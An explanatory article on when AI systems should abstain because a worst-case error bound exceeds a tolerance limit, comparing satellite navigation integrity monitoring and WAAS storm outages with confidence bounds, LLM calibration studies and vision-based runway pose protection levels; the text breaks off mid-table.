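# Abstention by AI systems when worst-case error bounds exceed a tolerance limit

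## What does it mean to stop when an error bound is too large?

Some safety-critical systems stop serving their users when they can no longer show that their error is small enough. In aviation, for example, a satellite navigation receiver estimates the aircraft's position, computes how far off that estimate could be, and compares the result with a fixed limit for the operation under way. If the result exceeds the limit, the receiver marks the position as unusable and the crew has to navigate by other means. Navigation engineers call this integrity monitoring. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an entry in the European Space Agency's online navigation encyclopedia, defines integrity as the trust a user can place in the correctness of a navigation system's information, and includes timely warnings in that definition.

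AI systems also make errors that usually nobody can see during use. Should an AI system stop when a bound on its error exceeds a limit? How can its developers compute such a bound when they know little about how the system goes wrong? How do the rules researchers have proposed for AI compare with integrity monitoring?

### Error, typical error, bound and limit

The actual error is the difference between what a system reports and what is true. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation*, point out that a navigation system cannot observe this error while it operates, because the true position is usually unavailable. Engineers can measure it only afterwards, or in a trial with a good enough reference. The same problem arises with language models, because developers can check a model's answers against an answer key in a test, but users usually don't have one.

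According to Navipedia, civil aviation tends to state accuracy at the 95th percentile, meaning that 95% of errors must be smaller than a given figure. A receiver that is accurate to within 5 metres in 95% of cases could be off by 6 metres or by 600 in the other 5%. Integrity requirements use percentiles between 99.999% and 99.9999999%, so errors may exceed the limit in only one case in 100,000 to one in a billion. A small average error is therefore not enough to satisfy an integrity requirement.

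An error bound is a computed value that the true error exceeds only with a stated small probability, given stated assumptions. In navigation, this bound is called the protection level. Yan and colleagues list assumptions about how errors behave when nothing is broken, how errors from different sources depend on each other, which faults can occur, and how often they do. If an engineer leaves out a fault or understates a variance, the bound can be too small even when the arithmetic is correct. For this reason, *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), a proposal for positioning vehicles in road tunnels, reserves the name "protection level" for a validated bound and treats any earlier one as only a candidate.

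The tolerance limit is the largest error, or error rate, acceptable for a given use. Navigation engineers call it the alert limit. It is set by the use and the people responsible for it, and does not depend on how well the system performs. NIST, the US standards institute, lists industry practice, an organisation's values, and legal or regulatory requirements among the factors that influence how much AI risk an organisation tolerates. ESA's *Aircraft integrity* (2020) illustrates the aviation case with an aircraft inside circles that cover all the places it might be, and wider circles that mark the alert level. When the inner circles grow until they reach the outer ones, the user gets an alarm.

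### The rule compares the bound with the limit

Nobody knows the actual error while the system is in use, so a stopping rule cannot depend on it. Instead, the system stops when the protection level exceeds the alert limit, whatever the position error is. *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram* (Tossaint, Samson and colleagues, 2006) gives the same rule for the systems that broadcast corrections to aircraft, and illustrates it with a vertical alert limit of 50 metres.

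Under that limit, a receiver that is 3 metres from the truth stops if it can bound its error only at 60 metres because the satellites in view are few or badly placed. Its position was good, but it could not establish this from the available satellites. If the error is instead 55 metres and the bound is 40, the receiver carries on, and the crew flies on dangerously wrong information. The rule allows some stops that turn out to be unnecessary in order to keep this second situation very rare. Integrity risk is the probability of the second situation, in which a system counts as usable while its error exceeds the limit and no timely warning arrives.

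One dangerous event does not prove that the bound was unsound. Yan and colleagues explain that the event may expose a fault the engineers left out, or it may be one of the rare cases that a correct bound allows for. A receiver can also have a small error today even though the uncertainty it reports is systematically too low. Independent checks can detect this problem before anything goes wrong.

### The size of one error and the rate of errors

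Each bound above is a length that applies to one position at one moment, and the receiver computes a new one as conditions change. Some AI research takes the same approach. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026), for instance, aims to bound the error of an aircraft position that software derives from camera images.

Most machine-learning work instead bounds the error rate, which is the share of cases a system gets wrong. An answer to a factual question, for example, is either right or wrong, so testers count errors rather than measure their size. A bound on the error rate covers a whole population of cases, so it is the same for easy and hard questions and can't be used to predict which answers will be wrong.

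An error rate can be calculated from error sizes by setting a limit in metres and counting each position that misses by more than that as one error. But the rate doesn't preserve the sizes, so the errors behind a rate of 0.2% could be trivial or fatal. A rate can also hide a group of users for whom the system does much worse. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set one threshold for a whole population of questions. When the mix of groups then shifted mildly, error rates exceeded the limit in up to 47% of their trials.

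### A worked example: 2 errors in 1,000 tests

Suppose a system is allowed to be wrong in at most 0.5% of cases. Its developers run 1,000 independent tests, drawn from the same kind of cases it will handle in use, and find 2 errors. The observed error rate is 0.2%, well below the limit.

But a worse system could have been lucky. If the true error rate were exactly 0.5%, about 12% of such test runs would still turn up two errors or fewer. The developers want to know how high the true rate could be before a result this good becomes really surprising, say with a chance of only 5%. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions*, derives the exact answer. The upper bound U is the error rate at which the chances of zero, one and two errors add up to 5%:

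(1 − U)^1000 + 1,000 · U · (1 − U)^999 + 499,500 · U² · (1 − U)^998 = 0.05

The solution is U ≈ 0.0063, or 0.63%. The observed rate meets the limit of 0.5% and the bound does not, so under a rule that compares the bound with the limit this system may not operate. Here is the same calculation for some neighbouring results:

| Errors | Tests | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Within 0.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
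| 1 | 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.47% | Yes |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.20% | 0.63% | No |
| 4 | 2,000 | 0.20% | 0.46% | Yes |

The system with 4 errors in 2,000 tests has the same observed rate as the one with 2 in 1,000. Its developers have simply gathered more evidence. (What a test with no errors at all can establish is a special case with its own shortcut.)

The 95% here is the confidence level. If the developers repeated the whole test many times and computed a new bound each time, at least 95% of those bounds would lie above the true rate. The error rate and the confidence level are both probabilities, but Scholz distinguishes them carefully. The error rate concerns future operation, while the confidence level concerns the chance that the test data produced a bound that is too low. Developers can get a lower bound by accepting less confidence. At 80%, the bound for 2 errors in 1,000 drops to about 0.43%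 and the system passes. They should therefore fix the confidence level before they see the data. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a NIST guide to testing instruments such as radiation detectors, describes a similar practice in which testers check whether the confidence bounds satisfy requirements set in advance.

Using the upper bound also means that the evidence must show that the system is good enough, not merely fail to show that it is bad. *Confidence intervals*, a page of NIST's statistics handbook, gives the example of a production process that may have at most 10% defective items, where 13% of a sample of 200 are defective. The 95% lower limit is 9.6%, so the data do not rule out that the process meets its requirement, and the test does not reject it. The stopping rule would reject the same process, because the upper limit is above 10%.

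### Declining one answer, or closing the service

Stopping can mean abstention or withdrawal. Abstention is declining one answer or action while the service continues, as when a model replies that it does not know. Withdrawal takes the whole service, or one of its functions, out of use. The fallback is what happens next, which may be handing over to a person or a simpler system, or just stopping. The EU's AI Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans among the ways to make high-risk AI systems robust.

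*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) shows how one system can include both abstention and withdrawal. It studies fast models that return a score instead of text, for automatic decisions such as whether to let a message through or block it. No human is available, so the system blocks doubtful messages. This is close to abstention, since other messages still get through. But if the test data do not support any score threshold at which letting messages through is safe enough, the system has to block everything, which the paper treats separately as non-deployment. The tunnel proposal in *Beyond Dead Reckoning* has an intermediate step. A bound above the limit puts the positioning system into a degraded state, and the fallback state is for cases in which the bound itself, the timing or the vehicle's identity is invalid.

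A model that abstains can be measured by its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. (Statisticians also use "coverage" for how often a bound or interval holds.) Neither measure is of much use alone. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Out of 10,000 questions, the first model gives 500 answers with 5 errors, and the second gives 8,000 answers with 800 errors. If selective risk is limited to 5%, only the first model qualifies, and it leaves 9,500 questions to the fallback. The first model may not be better at identifying which of its answers are correct, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions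 on which it was most confident.

A model that always abstains has zero coverage, and its selective risk is undefined because there are no answers to divide by. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares answering with abstaining using a score that depends on a threshold τ between 0 and 1. A correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong answer scores −τ, and an abstention scores 0. Answering therefore scores higher than abstaining only if the share of correct answers is above τ.

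### Why a model's stated confidence is not a bound

Many AI models can output a confidence figure for an answer. That figure can be wrong like any other output, so comparing it directly with the tolerance limit is not a reliable substitute for using an error bound. The bound is calculated from the number of errors the model made on cases with known answers, with an allowance for the possibility that the count was low by chance.

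Stated confidence would be enough if it were perfectly calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence were right 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Messoudi and Mansar prove this for their setting. If risk scores are perfectly calibrated and only messages scoring below 15% are let through, at most 15% of those messages are harmful. Current models are not perfectly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry and estimate its chance of settling each one. Its estimates averaged 61.7% over 87 valid problems, and it solved 9 of them, or 10.3%. The model had kept only problems it rated at 50% or more, which may account for part of the gap. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports an audit of question answering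 by models from six laboratories, in which 120 of 167 wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more out of 100.

There is also no standard correction for miscalibrated confidence. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), which tested whether models could name the author of a text, the Claude models were underconfident, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% confidence and 5% accuracy. Picking the most capable model does not solve the problem, since the most accurate of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated.

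Stated confidence is still useful for ranking. ChatGPT solved 4 of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A developer can therefore use confidence to choose which inputs a model should decline, and then use test results to bound the error rate on the rest. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) reports that raw uncertainty thresholds alone do not reliably control errors among accepted answers, even when the scores separate right answers from wrong ones reasonably well.

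Messoudi and Mansar tested each approach on 47 pairings of a model and a dataset, with six error limits from 5% to 50%. When they took the scores at face value, the error rate on fresh data exceeded the limit in 42% of the settings where they could measure it, once by 73 percentage points. When they chose the threshold by the observed error rate on test data, the figure was 51.7%, although the excesses were much smaller. This is roughly as expected, because the method favours thresholds whose observed error rate is just under the limit, and the true rate is then about as likely to be above the limit as below it. A statistical bound at 90% confidence reduced the figure to 7.8%, but left no usable threshold in 129 of the 282 settings. At the 5% limit, it allowed deployment in only 10 of the 47 pairings.

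## How does a satellite navigation receiver decide that its position is unusable?

A satellite navigation receiver computes a new error bound for every position it reports, using the satellites in view and a model of how their signals can go wrong. Aviation authorities set the limit for this bound in advance, along with the acceptable remaining risk and the time allowed for a warning to reach the crew.

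### The requirements for one type of approach

In an LPV-200 landing approach, satellite navigation guides the aircraft horizontally and vertically until it is 200 feet (about 60 metres) above the ground, where the pilot must either see the runway or break off the landing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supports these approaches with its Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), a network of ground stations that monitors the GPS satellites and sends corrections and error bounds to aircraft. The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2024) lists LPV-200 alert limits of 40 metres horizontally and 35 metres vertically.

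The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the moment the error exceeds the alert limit and an effective warning. For WAAS it is 6.2 seconds, according to the FAA's *Wide-Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2004). If no such warning arrives in time, the crew has hazardously misleading information, and the integrity risk is the probability of this event. In its reports, the FAA also counts any error that exceeds the protection level for 6.2 seconds or more, even if it is still below the alert limit.

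In simulations of LPV-200, *Jackknife ARAIM* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) allowed an integrity risk of one in ten million per approach, following the recommendations of a joint EU-US working group. It assigned 98% of this allowed risk to the vertical direction.

Continuity is the probability that a service usable at the start of the approach stays usable to its end. It matters because a crew that loses guidance close to the ground has to abandon the landing. Real faults and false alarms both reduce it, and the same simulations allowed about four in a million for false alarms alone. Availability is the share of time the service may be used. From April to June 2024, the FAA measured an LPV-200 availability of between 98.69% and 99.31% at its stations in the contiguous United States. These requirements conflict, and Pullen and Joerger, in *GNSS Integrity and Receiver Autonomous Integrity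 Monitoring (RAIM)*, treat the trade-off as part of the definition of integrity. An engineer can always lower the integrity risk by widening the bounds, but the bounds will then exceed the alert limit more often.

### How redundant measurements reveal a fault

A receiver measures how long each satellite's signal took to arrive and converts the delay into a distance. It solves for four unknowns (three coordinates and the error of its own clock), so it needs at least four satellites. With exactly four, it can find a position that fits all the distances perfectly even if one of them is wrong by a kilometre. A fifth satellite lets the receiver check for such an error, because five distances will usually agree on one position only if none of them is badly wrong. Engineers call this check receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. With six satellites, the receiver can also identify the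 faulty measurement and drop it.

Real measurements never agree exactly. The receiver therefore chooses the position that minimises the weighted sum of the squared disagreements, with less weight on noisier signals. Close to an approximate position, this is a linear calculation:

x̂ = S·y, where S = (GᵀWG)⁻¹GᵀW

Here y is the list of measurements, G describes the directions to the satellites and W holds the weights. Each entry of S is the sensitivity of the position in one direction to an error in one satellite's measured distance. If the entry for the vertical direction and satellite 3 is 0.8, an error of 10 metres in the distance to satellite 3 moves the vertical position by 8 metres. An engineer can therefore calculate how any signal error changes the position, whereas a neural network has no such fixed and known coefficients.

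The receiver then compares each measured distance with the distance implied by its estimated position. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the method to road vehicles, describes the classical test. The receiver squares and weights the differences, adds them up, and compares the sum with a threshold. If the errors are normally distributed and there are no faults, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns, so seven satellites leave three. The engineer can use this distribution to find the threshold for any chosen rate of false alarms.

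If the test fails, the receiver drops the satellite whose difference is largest relative to its expected size and tests again. Hu and colleagues use this only as a first screen, because buildings can block or reflect several signals at once, which may cause the procedure to drop the wrong satellite.

A moderate satellite fault can pass the test because it can be indistinguishable from measurement noise. The protection level therefore has to cover the position error from the worst fault that the test could miss.

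### Why an unrestricted fault makes the bound infinite

Suppose the measured distance to one satellite is wrong by an unknown amount f. The position error then includes f multiplied by that satellite's sensitivity. If f could be any number, no finite bound would cover the position error. A finite bound is possible only because a large f would set off the alarm.

A simplified case with one unknown shows how this works. Five instruments measure the same height, each with a standard deviation of 5 metres, and the system reports their average. If the first instrument is wrong by f, the average moves by f/5, so a fault of one kilometre would move it by 200 metres. But the system can also compute the difference t between the first instrument and the average of the other four. By simple algebra:

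average of all five = average of the other four + t/5

The faulty instrument does not affect the first term, and the system can observe t. If the system raises an alarm whenever t exceeds a threshold T in either direction, then when there is no alarm, the fault can have moved the result at most T/5 from the average of the four healthy instruments.

The noise in t has a standard deviation of about 5.6 metres. Setting the threshold T at five standard deviations, or 28 metres, causes fewer than one false alarm in a million and makes T/5 equal to 5.6 metres. The average of the four healthy instruments also has an error, with a standard deviation of 2.5 metres. The risk budget determines how many of these standard deviations the bound must include.

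Suppose the total budget is one in ten million. The engineer assigns half of it to the case without a fault and a tenth to each of the five possible single faults, so each fault may contribute a risk of one in 100 million. If an instrument is faulty in one approach in 100,000, the bound may fail in one in 1,000 of those approaches. A normal distribution leaves one case in 1,000 outside 3.29 standard deviations, which here is 8.2 metres. The bound for this fault is 8.2 + 5.6 = 13.8 metres. The bound for the case without a fault is 12.2 metres, since the average of all five has a standard deviation of 2.24 metres and the budget requires a multiplier of 5.45. The system reports the larger bound, 13.8 metres.

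With only one instrument, there would be nothing to compare it with, so the bound would be infinite. The bound would also be infinite if all five instruments can share one fault, because their readings would then agree and all be wrong.

### The protection level formula and its list of faults

The protection level of a satellite receiver has the same form. If the errors follow normal distributions and at most one satellite is faulty, the formula that Yan and colleagues derive in the jackknife study comes down to:

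PL = the largest value, over all fault cases k, of K_k·σ_k + |S_k|·T_k + b_k

- σ_k is the standard deviation of the position computed without the suspected satellite.
- K_k is the multiplier that follows from this fault's probability and its share of the risk budget.
- S_k is the suspected satellite's sensitivity, and T_k is the threshold of its test.
- b_k allows for small constant distortions that are present even in healthy signals.

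The middle term disappears in the case without a fault, and becomes the threshold of a test on the faults' combined effect when there are several at once.

The maximum covers only faults on the list, so engineers have to decide in advance which faults can happen and how often. The jackknife study assumes that a given satellite is faulty in one of every 100,000 approaches, and that a whole constellation (all of GPS, for example) is faulty in one of every 10,000. With ten satellites in view, the chance that one of them is faulty is about one in 10,000. This is a thousand times the whole risk budget, so the receiver has to monitor single faults. The chance of two independent satellite faults at once is about 4.5 in a billion, and the receiver may leave these out if it deducts their probability from the budget.

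Traditional RAIM assumes at most one faulty satellite and protects only the horizontal position. Advanced RAIM, or ARAIM, combines several constellations, accounts for simultaneous and constellation-wide faults, and aims to support vertical guidance. The convenient assumption that satellites fail independently can be wrong. Yan and colleagues mention a 2002 episode in which one erroneous correction term gave several GPS satellites range errors of up to 16 metres over the same few days.

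### A worked comparison with the limit

If we consider only the fault-free case, ignore the constant distortions, and assign it the full budget of one in ten million, a normal distribution puts the limit at 5.33 standard deviations in either direction.

| Standard deviation of vertical error | Protection level | Alert limit | Usable for LPV-200? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 5.33 × 5 ≈ 27 m | 35 m | Yes |
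| 7 m | 5.33 × 7 ≈ 37 m | 35 m | No |

The receiver must declare its position unusable when the standard deviation of the vertical error exceeds about 6.6 metres. At 7 metres, the chance that the error exceeds 35 metres is only about six in ten million, but the maximum allowed is one in ten million.

Ground stations in the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) watch for satellite faults, and the FAA treats the vertical protection level in the aircraft as 5.33 standard deviations and the horizontal one as 6.

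### Overbounding and its cost

The multiplier of 5.33 is correct only if the errors follow a normal distribution far into the tails. Real satellite errors often have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than a normal distribution with the same standard deviation would predict. Suppose that 99% of errors come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and 1% from one with a standard deviation of 5 metres. The overall standard deviation is 1.1 metres, so the usual calculation gives a bound of about 6 metres, but one error in ten million exceeds about 22 metres.

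Engineers deal with this by overbounding, which means replacing the poorly known distribution with a wider and simpler one, usually normal, that gives large errors at least as much probability as they really have. In this example, the normal distribution needs a standard deviation of at least 4.1 metres to cover the 22-metre point, nearly four times the true value. The receiver then treats all its errors as if they were that spread out, so its protection level often exceeds the limit even when the position is good.

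In the jackknife study, Yan and colleagues measured how much this reduces availability. They modelled the satellites' orbit and clock errors on three years of real data, and simulated 288 places around the world at 144 times of day. They compared normal overbounds with a tighter kind built from a mixture of distributions. Their fault test, known in statistics as a jackknife, leaves out one satellite at a time and compares its measurement with the one predicted from the rest. They proved that it performs as well as the standard ARAIM test, so the gains below come from the error model, not the test.

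| Satellites | Overbound | 99.5th percentile of vertical protection level at most places | Share of the Earth with LPV-200 at least 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Normal | Above 50 m | 15% |
| GPS | Mixture | Below 45 m | 89% |
| GPS and Galileo | Normal | Above 60 m | 0% |
| GPS and Galileo | Mixture | Below 40 m | 63% |

With normal overbounds, adding the European Galileo satellites made the service worse, because Galileo's errors had such heavy tails that the normal distributions covering them became very wide. Earlier studies concluded that GPS and Galileo together could provide LPV-200 worldwide. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to those studies' assumed error models, which were more optimistic than the measured data. One of the studies, for example, set the standard deviation of Galileo's satellite errors at 0.96 metres.

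The improvement is large, but even the tighter bounds reached 99.5% availability on less than 8% of the Earth. They are also slow to compute. With both constellations, one calculation took a median of about 60 seconds on a laptop, while a receiver has to warn its user within about six seconds. The simulation drew its satellite errors from the same data the researchers had used to fit the overbounds, so it is good evidence about availability but could not have shown whether the error model is wrong for future satellites.

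### A correct calculation can rest on the wrong error model

Yan and colleagues' 2026 paper on integrity and credibility treats this last problem separately. Integrity concerns whether the risk of dangerous use without warning is small enough for a given operation. Credibility concerns whether the evidence and modelling justify the uncertainty the system reports.

The paper describes two ways credibility can fail. First, the evidence may be out of date, selective or badly weighted, or related errors may be counted as independent. Second, the model may not fit the process that produces the errors. It may understate their spread, or assume the wrong structure and miss a constant shift. These two modelling mistakes need different remedies, because widening a distribution does not remove a shift.

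Engineers can partly check whether the reported error variances are accurate. With an accurate reference position, they can divide each squared error by the variance the system reported for it. The average should be close to 1 for each coordinate, and an average of 4 would mean that errors were typically twice as large as reported. Without a reference, they can check whether new measurements differ from their predicted values by about as much as the model expects. Both checks mostly test ordinary errors, but an integrity budget depends on errors that occur once in ten million cases.

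In road tests by Hu and colleagues, the protection level covered the actual error at every moment when it was valid, although the error once reached 96% of the bound. They do not present this as validation of the risk budget. Errors change slowly during a drive, so thousands of successive measurements contain far fewer independent tests, and a record without failures establishes little. They also found that a bound based only on the estimator's own reported uncertainty left no measurable margin, because it did not account for slowly changing biases in the measured distances.

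A position can be unusable even when its reported uncertainty is credible. Yan and colleagues describe a hypothetical system whose position becomes inaccurate, whose reported uncertainty grows to match, and which withdraws its information in time. Its reported uncertainty can still be credible, and its users are safe. Something very similar happened to WAAS in its first year of operation.

### The storms of October 2003

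Free electrons in the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere, delay GPS signals. WAAS broadcasts a correction for this delay at each point on a grid, along with a bound on the remaining error. Sparks and Altshuler explain in *Quantitative Comparison of Ionospheric Storms over North America* that regions of unusually high electron density form during an ionospheric storm and typically last several hours. The delay then changes quickly from place to place, so corrections based on scattered ground stations become less reliable.

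The FAA had commissioned WAAS in July 2003. On 29 October, after a solar flare, the service lost vertical guidance throughout its coverage area. According to the FAA, the first interruption lasted about 15 hours, from 17:00 GMT until 8:00 the next morning. Guidance returned for 11 hours, then failed again for about 11.3 hours, until 6:20 on 31 October. Aircraft were without vertical guidance from WAAS for about 26 of 37 hours. The times are approximate because the storm spread across the area gradually and service returned gradually.

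The vertical alert limit was then 50 metres, because WAAS did not yet offer LPV-200. The 95th-percentile vertical error over the whole quarter was between 1.1 and 2.6 metres, depending on the station, but during the storm it rose to about 15 metres at many locations. Some places briefly had errors of more than 50 metres. WAAS detected the storm and raised its broadcast error bounds, which raised the protection levels in receivers. The FAA found that the protection levels covered the actual errors everywhere in the coverage area, and it recorded no hazardously misleading information that quarter. Vertical error was largest relative to its bound in Oakland, where it was still less than half the bound.

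Most of the positions that WAAS withdrew were probably good enough to use. The FAA's receiver in Washington had a vertical protection level above 50 metres for about 34 hours during the quarter, which also included a second storm in November. During those hours, 95% of its vertical errors were below about 22 metres. In Seattle, the protection level was above 50 metres for 28 hours, and 95% of the vertical errors during that time were below 26 metres. But a crew in the air had no reference position to compare against, so it could not have told the good hours from the moments when the error jumped.

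WAAS still supported simpler approaches without vertical guidance throughout its coverage area for the whole storm. These approaches have a horizontal alert limit of 556 metres, so they could still use signals that were unusable for approaches with tighter limits.

### The storm of May 2024

Another severe storm reached North America on 10 May 2024. According to *DR 158*, an FAA technical report (Wanner, 2024), the vertical protection level in Albuquerque passed the LPV-200 limit of 35 metres at about 19:13 UTC. Five minutes later it reached 50.5 metres, above the limit for ordinary LPV approaches. Both services returned there at 10:25 the next morning, when the bound fell to 29 metres. All 1,921 airports with LPV approaches in the contiguous United States lost them for about 15 hours or slightly more, and the 614 of these that also have LPV-200 approaches lost that service for 15 to 16 hours.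 Basic horizontal approaches again remained available, but WAAS also lost LP approaches, a horizontal type with a tighter alert limit of 40 metres.

Part of this outage came from a deliberate rule. WAAS has an Extreme Storm Detector for storms that affect more than half of the coverage area for over an hour. Once it trips, WAAS sets the ionospheric error bound to 45 metres at every grid point for eight hours, which makes vertical guidance impossible whatever the local conditions are. The system tests whether it can return to normal only after those eight hours. In 2024, the detector entered its warning state at 20:55, after the protection levels in Albuquerque and Boston had exceeded their limits. The ordinary comparison of protection levels with their limits had already stopped the service at those stations, and the detector then kept it from returning too early. When the detector cleared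 the next morning, the error bound at the centre of the country fell from 45 metres to 3 within minutes. Wanner says the system operated as designed.

The same rule determines which approaches pilots can fly during such storms. According to the FAA's *SatNav News* (2024), when the detector trips, pilots lose LP approaches as well as the vertically guided ones, but they can still fly basic horizontal approaches, which do not require a WAAS receiver.

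LPV-200 was unavailable 0.69% of the time at Cleveland, the best-served station in the contiguous United States that quarter. A 15-hour outage is about 0.7% of a three-month period, so the one storm probably accounts for nearly all of the unavailability there.

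## Can a neural network's measurement be bounded in the same way?

A satellite receiver's bound depends on known sensitivities, which a neural network that turned a camera image directly into a position would not have. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues therefore use the network only to find known points of a runway in the image, such as the four corners, and calculate the position from them with ordinary geometry. Each point, like a satellite, then provides one of several measurements that could be faulty.

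Among bounds for systems built on neural networks, this is the closest so far to a satellite protection level. But the bound depends on how often the network gets a point badly wrong, and nobody has measured that rate.

### From a runway image to a position

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), which presents a public set of simulated runway images, describes a landing system with three stages. A network finds the runway and draws a box around it. The software then crops the image to that box and locates the runway's corners. The last stage computes the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation) and needs no machine learning. The design follows one by the company Daedalean. Daedalean flight-tested a neural-network landing system in Florida in March 2021 with FAA members on board, according to *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network based runway landing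 guidance* (Future Transport News).

The network in the protection-level method outputs a horizontal and a vertical pixel coordinate for each corner, with a standard deviation for each coordinate. The software also has the corners' real coordinates and the camera's properties, so it can calculate where the corners would appear from any pose. It searches for the pose at which the calculated corners best match the measured ones, giving less weight to corners with a large standard deviation. A pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. Four corners provide eight measurements, which leaves two for checking.

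Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, built such a network and the check that goes with it. They trained on 10,093 images from the original LARD dataset, validated on another 1,261, and did no flight tests. Their three networks had average errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels. The networks' standard deviations were slightly too small, and they suggest raising them by about 20% for safety-critical use.

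The check is the same chi-squared test that satellite receivers use. In images without an artificial fault, the weighted sum of squared disagreements closely followed the theoretical distribution. The researchers then shifted the far corners of the runway by 184 metres in every validation image to imitate a common failure, in which the network places the far end too close to the aircraft. No pose fits such a runway, and the test statistic clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones.

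But a fault of 184 metres is easy to detect. The 2025 work did not calculate how much damage a fault just small enough to pass the test could do.

### The worst fault that can pass the test

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues count an error as a fault if it does not fit the normal distribution the network outputs, such as a misidentified corner or runway edge. If faults could take any form, the bound would be infinite, as it would be for satellites. So they list the possible faults. With four corners, they consider one faulty corner at a time.

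A faulty corner can be displaced in any direction within the image. Part of the displacement looks like a change in the aircraft's pose, and the calculation absorbs it. Only the remainder shows up as a disagreement between the corners. For each possible direction, the researchers calculate a slope:

g = error in the position ÷ visible disagreement

A fault with a high slope shifts the estimated position a long way but is hard to detect. A closed-form formula gives the worst fault direction for each corner, so the method doesn't require guessing how the network tends to fail.

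The size of the worst fault depends on the test's threshold and on the risk budget. The simulation described below allows one false alarm in 100,000 fault-free images, which gives a calculated threshold of 4.8 standard deviations of the noise. The risk budget is also one in 100,000, and half of it is allotted to faults. If each corner is faulty in one of 10,000 images, about four images in 10,000 contain a faulty corner, and the test can miss at most one in 80 of these to stay within the budget. A fault missed at that rate has a visible disagreement λ of about 7.0 standard deviations.

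The protection level for each direction is then:

PL = g·λ + k·σ

Here g is the largest slope over all the corners, and σ is the standard deviation of the position error that ordinary noise causes. The multiplier k, about 4.6, follows from the other half of the risk budget. As in the satellite formula, one term covers the worst undetected fault and another covers noise. Perspective is not linear, so the software has to recalculate the slopes around each estimated pose, and the bound is valid only if that estimate is reasonably close to the true pose.

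### The simulated bounds

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues tried the formula on a simulated runway, 3 kilometres long and 50 metres wide, seen by a camera of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. They used no network and no images. Instead, they calculated where the runway points should appear and added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one pixel. The weakest bound was the one along the runway's direction:

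| Distance to runway | Runway points | Orientation | Along-track protection level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 4 | Estimated from the image | Over 700 m |
| 2 km | 4 | Supplied by other sensors | Under 140 m |
| 1 km | 4 | Estimated from the image | Over 400 m |
| 1 km | 20 | Estimated from the image | About 32 m |
| 1 km | 30 | Estimated from the image | Under 26 m |

The bound is over 400 metres, even though one pixel of this camera covers only about 14 centimetres at 1 kilometre. It is so large because the aircraft sees the runway head-on. Flying slightly further forward and tilting the nose slightly move the corners in nearly the same way, so the two are hard to tell apart from the image. Four corners also leave only two spare measurements to detect a fault.

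Supplying the orientation from inertial sensors removes most of this ambiguity. At 2 kilometres, the sideways and vertical bounds fall from between 24 and 52 metres to about 2.5 and 6 metres. But the calculation treats the supplied orientation as exact. An error of 0.1° in the nose angle would move the near corners in the image about as far as a 3.5-metre change in height would, so a real system would have to add the sensors' errors to the bound.

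Using more points also reduces the bound. Once there are more than a few, quadrupling their number roughly halves it. With 20 points, the along-track bound at 1 kilometre is within the 40-metre horizontal limit for an LPV-200 approach. This comparison favours the camera, because the simulation allows a hundred times as much risk as the satellite studies do for such an approach.

The bound is proportional to the noise, so the assumption of one-pixel noise matters too. The errors that Valentin and colleagues measured seem to support it, but their network worked on crops of 224 by 224 pixels, and they shrank any image whose runway did not fit. In the simulated camera's image, the runway is about 830 pixels tall at 1 kilometre. It would have to shrink by a factor of about four, so a one-pixel error in the crop would be about a four-pixel error in the original. Unless the network could work on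 larger crops, the bound would be about four times as large.

### Nobody knows the fault rate

Years of monitoring data support the fault rates that engineers assume for satellites. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable record exists for networks that find runway points. They assume that each point is faulty in one of every 10,000 images and that faults are independent, and they leave measuring the rate to future work. The 1,261 validation images of the earlier study would be far too few to establish a rate that low.

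If the true fault rate is higher than assumed, two or more of the four corners are more likely to be faulty at once. When two are faulty, the two good ones supply four measurements for six unknowns, so the software has no spare measurements to check against. The algorithm therefore subtracts the probability of two or more faults from the risk budget before it calculates the bound. If each corner is faulty with probability p, this probability is about 6p², because four corners form six pairs. The figures below are calculated from the published algorithm and are not results that the paper reports.

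| Fault rate per corner (p) | Chance of two or more faults | Share of risk budget used | Fault multiplier λ | Noise multiplier k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06 in a million | 0.6% | 7.0 | 4.6 |
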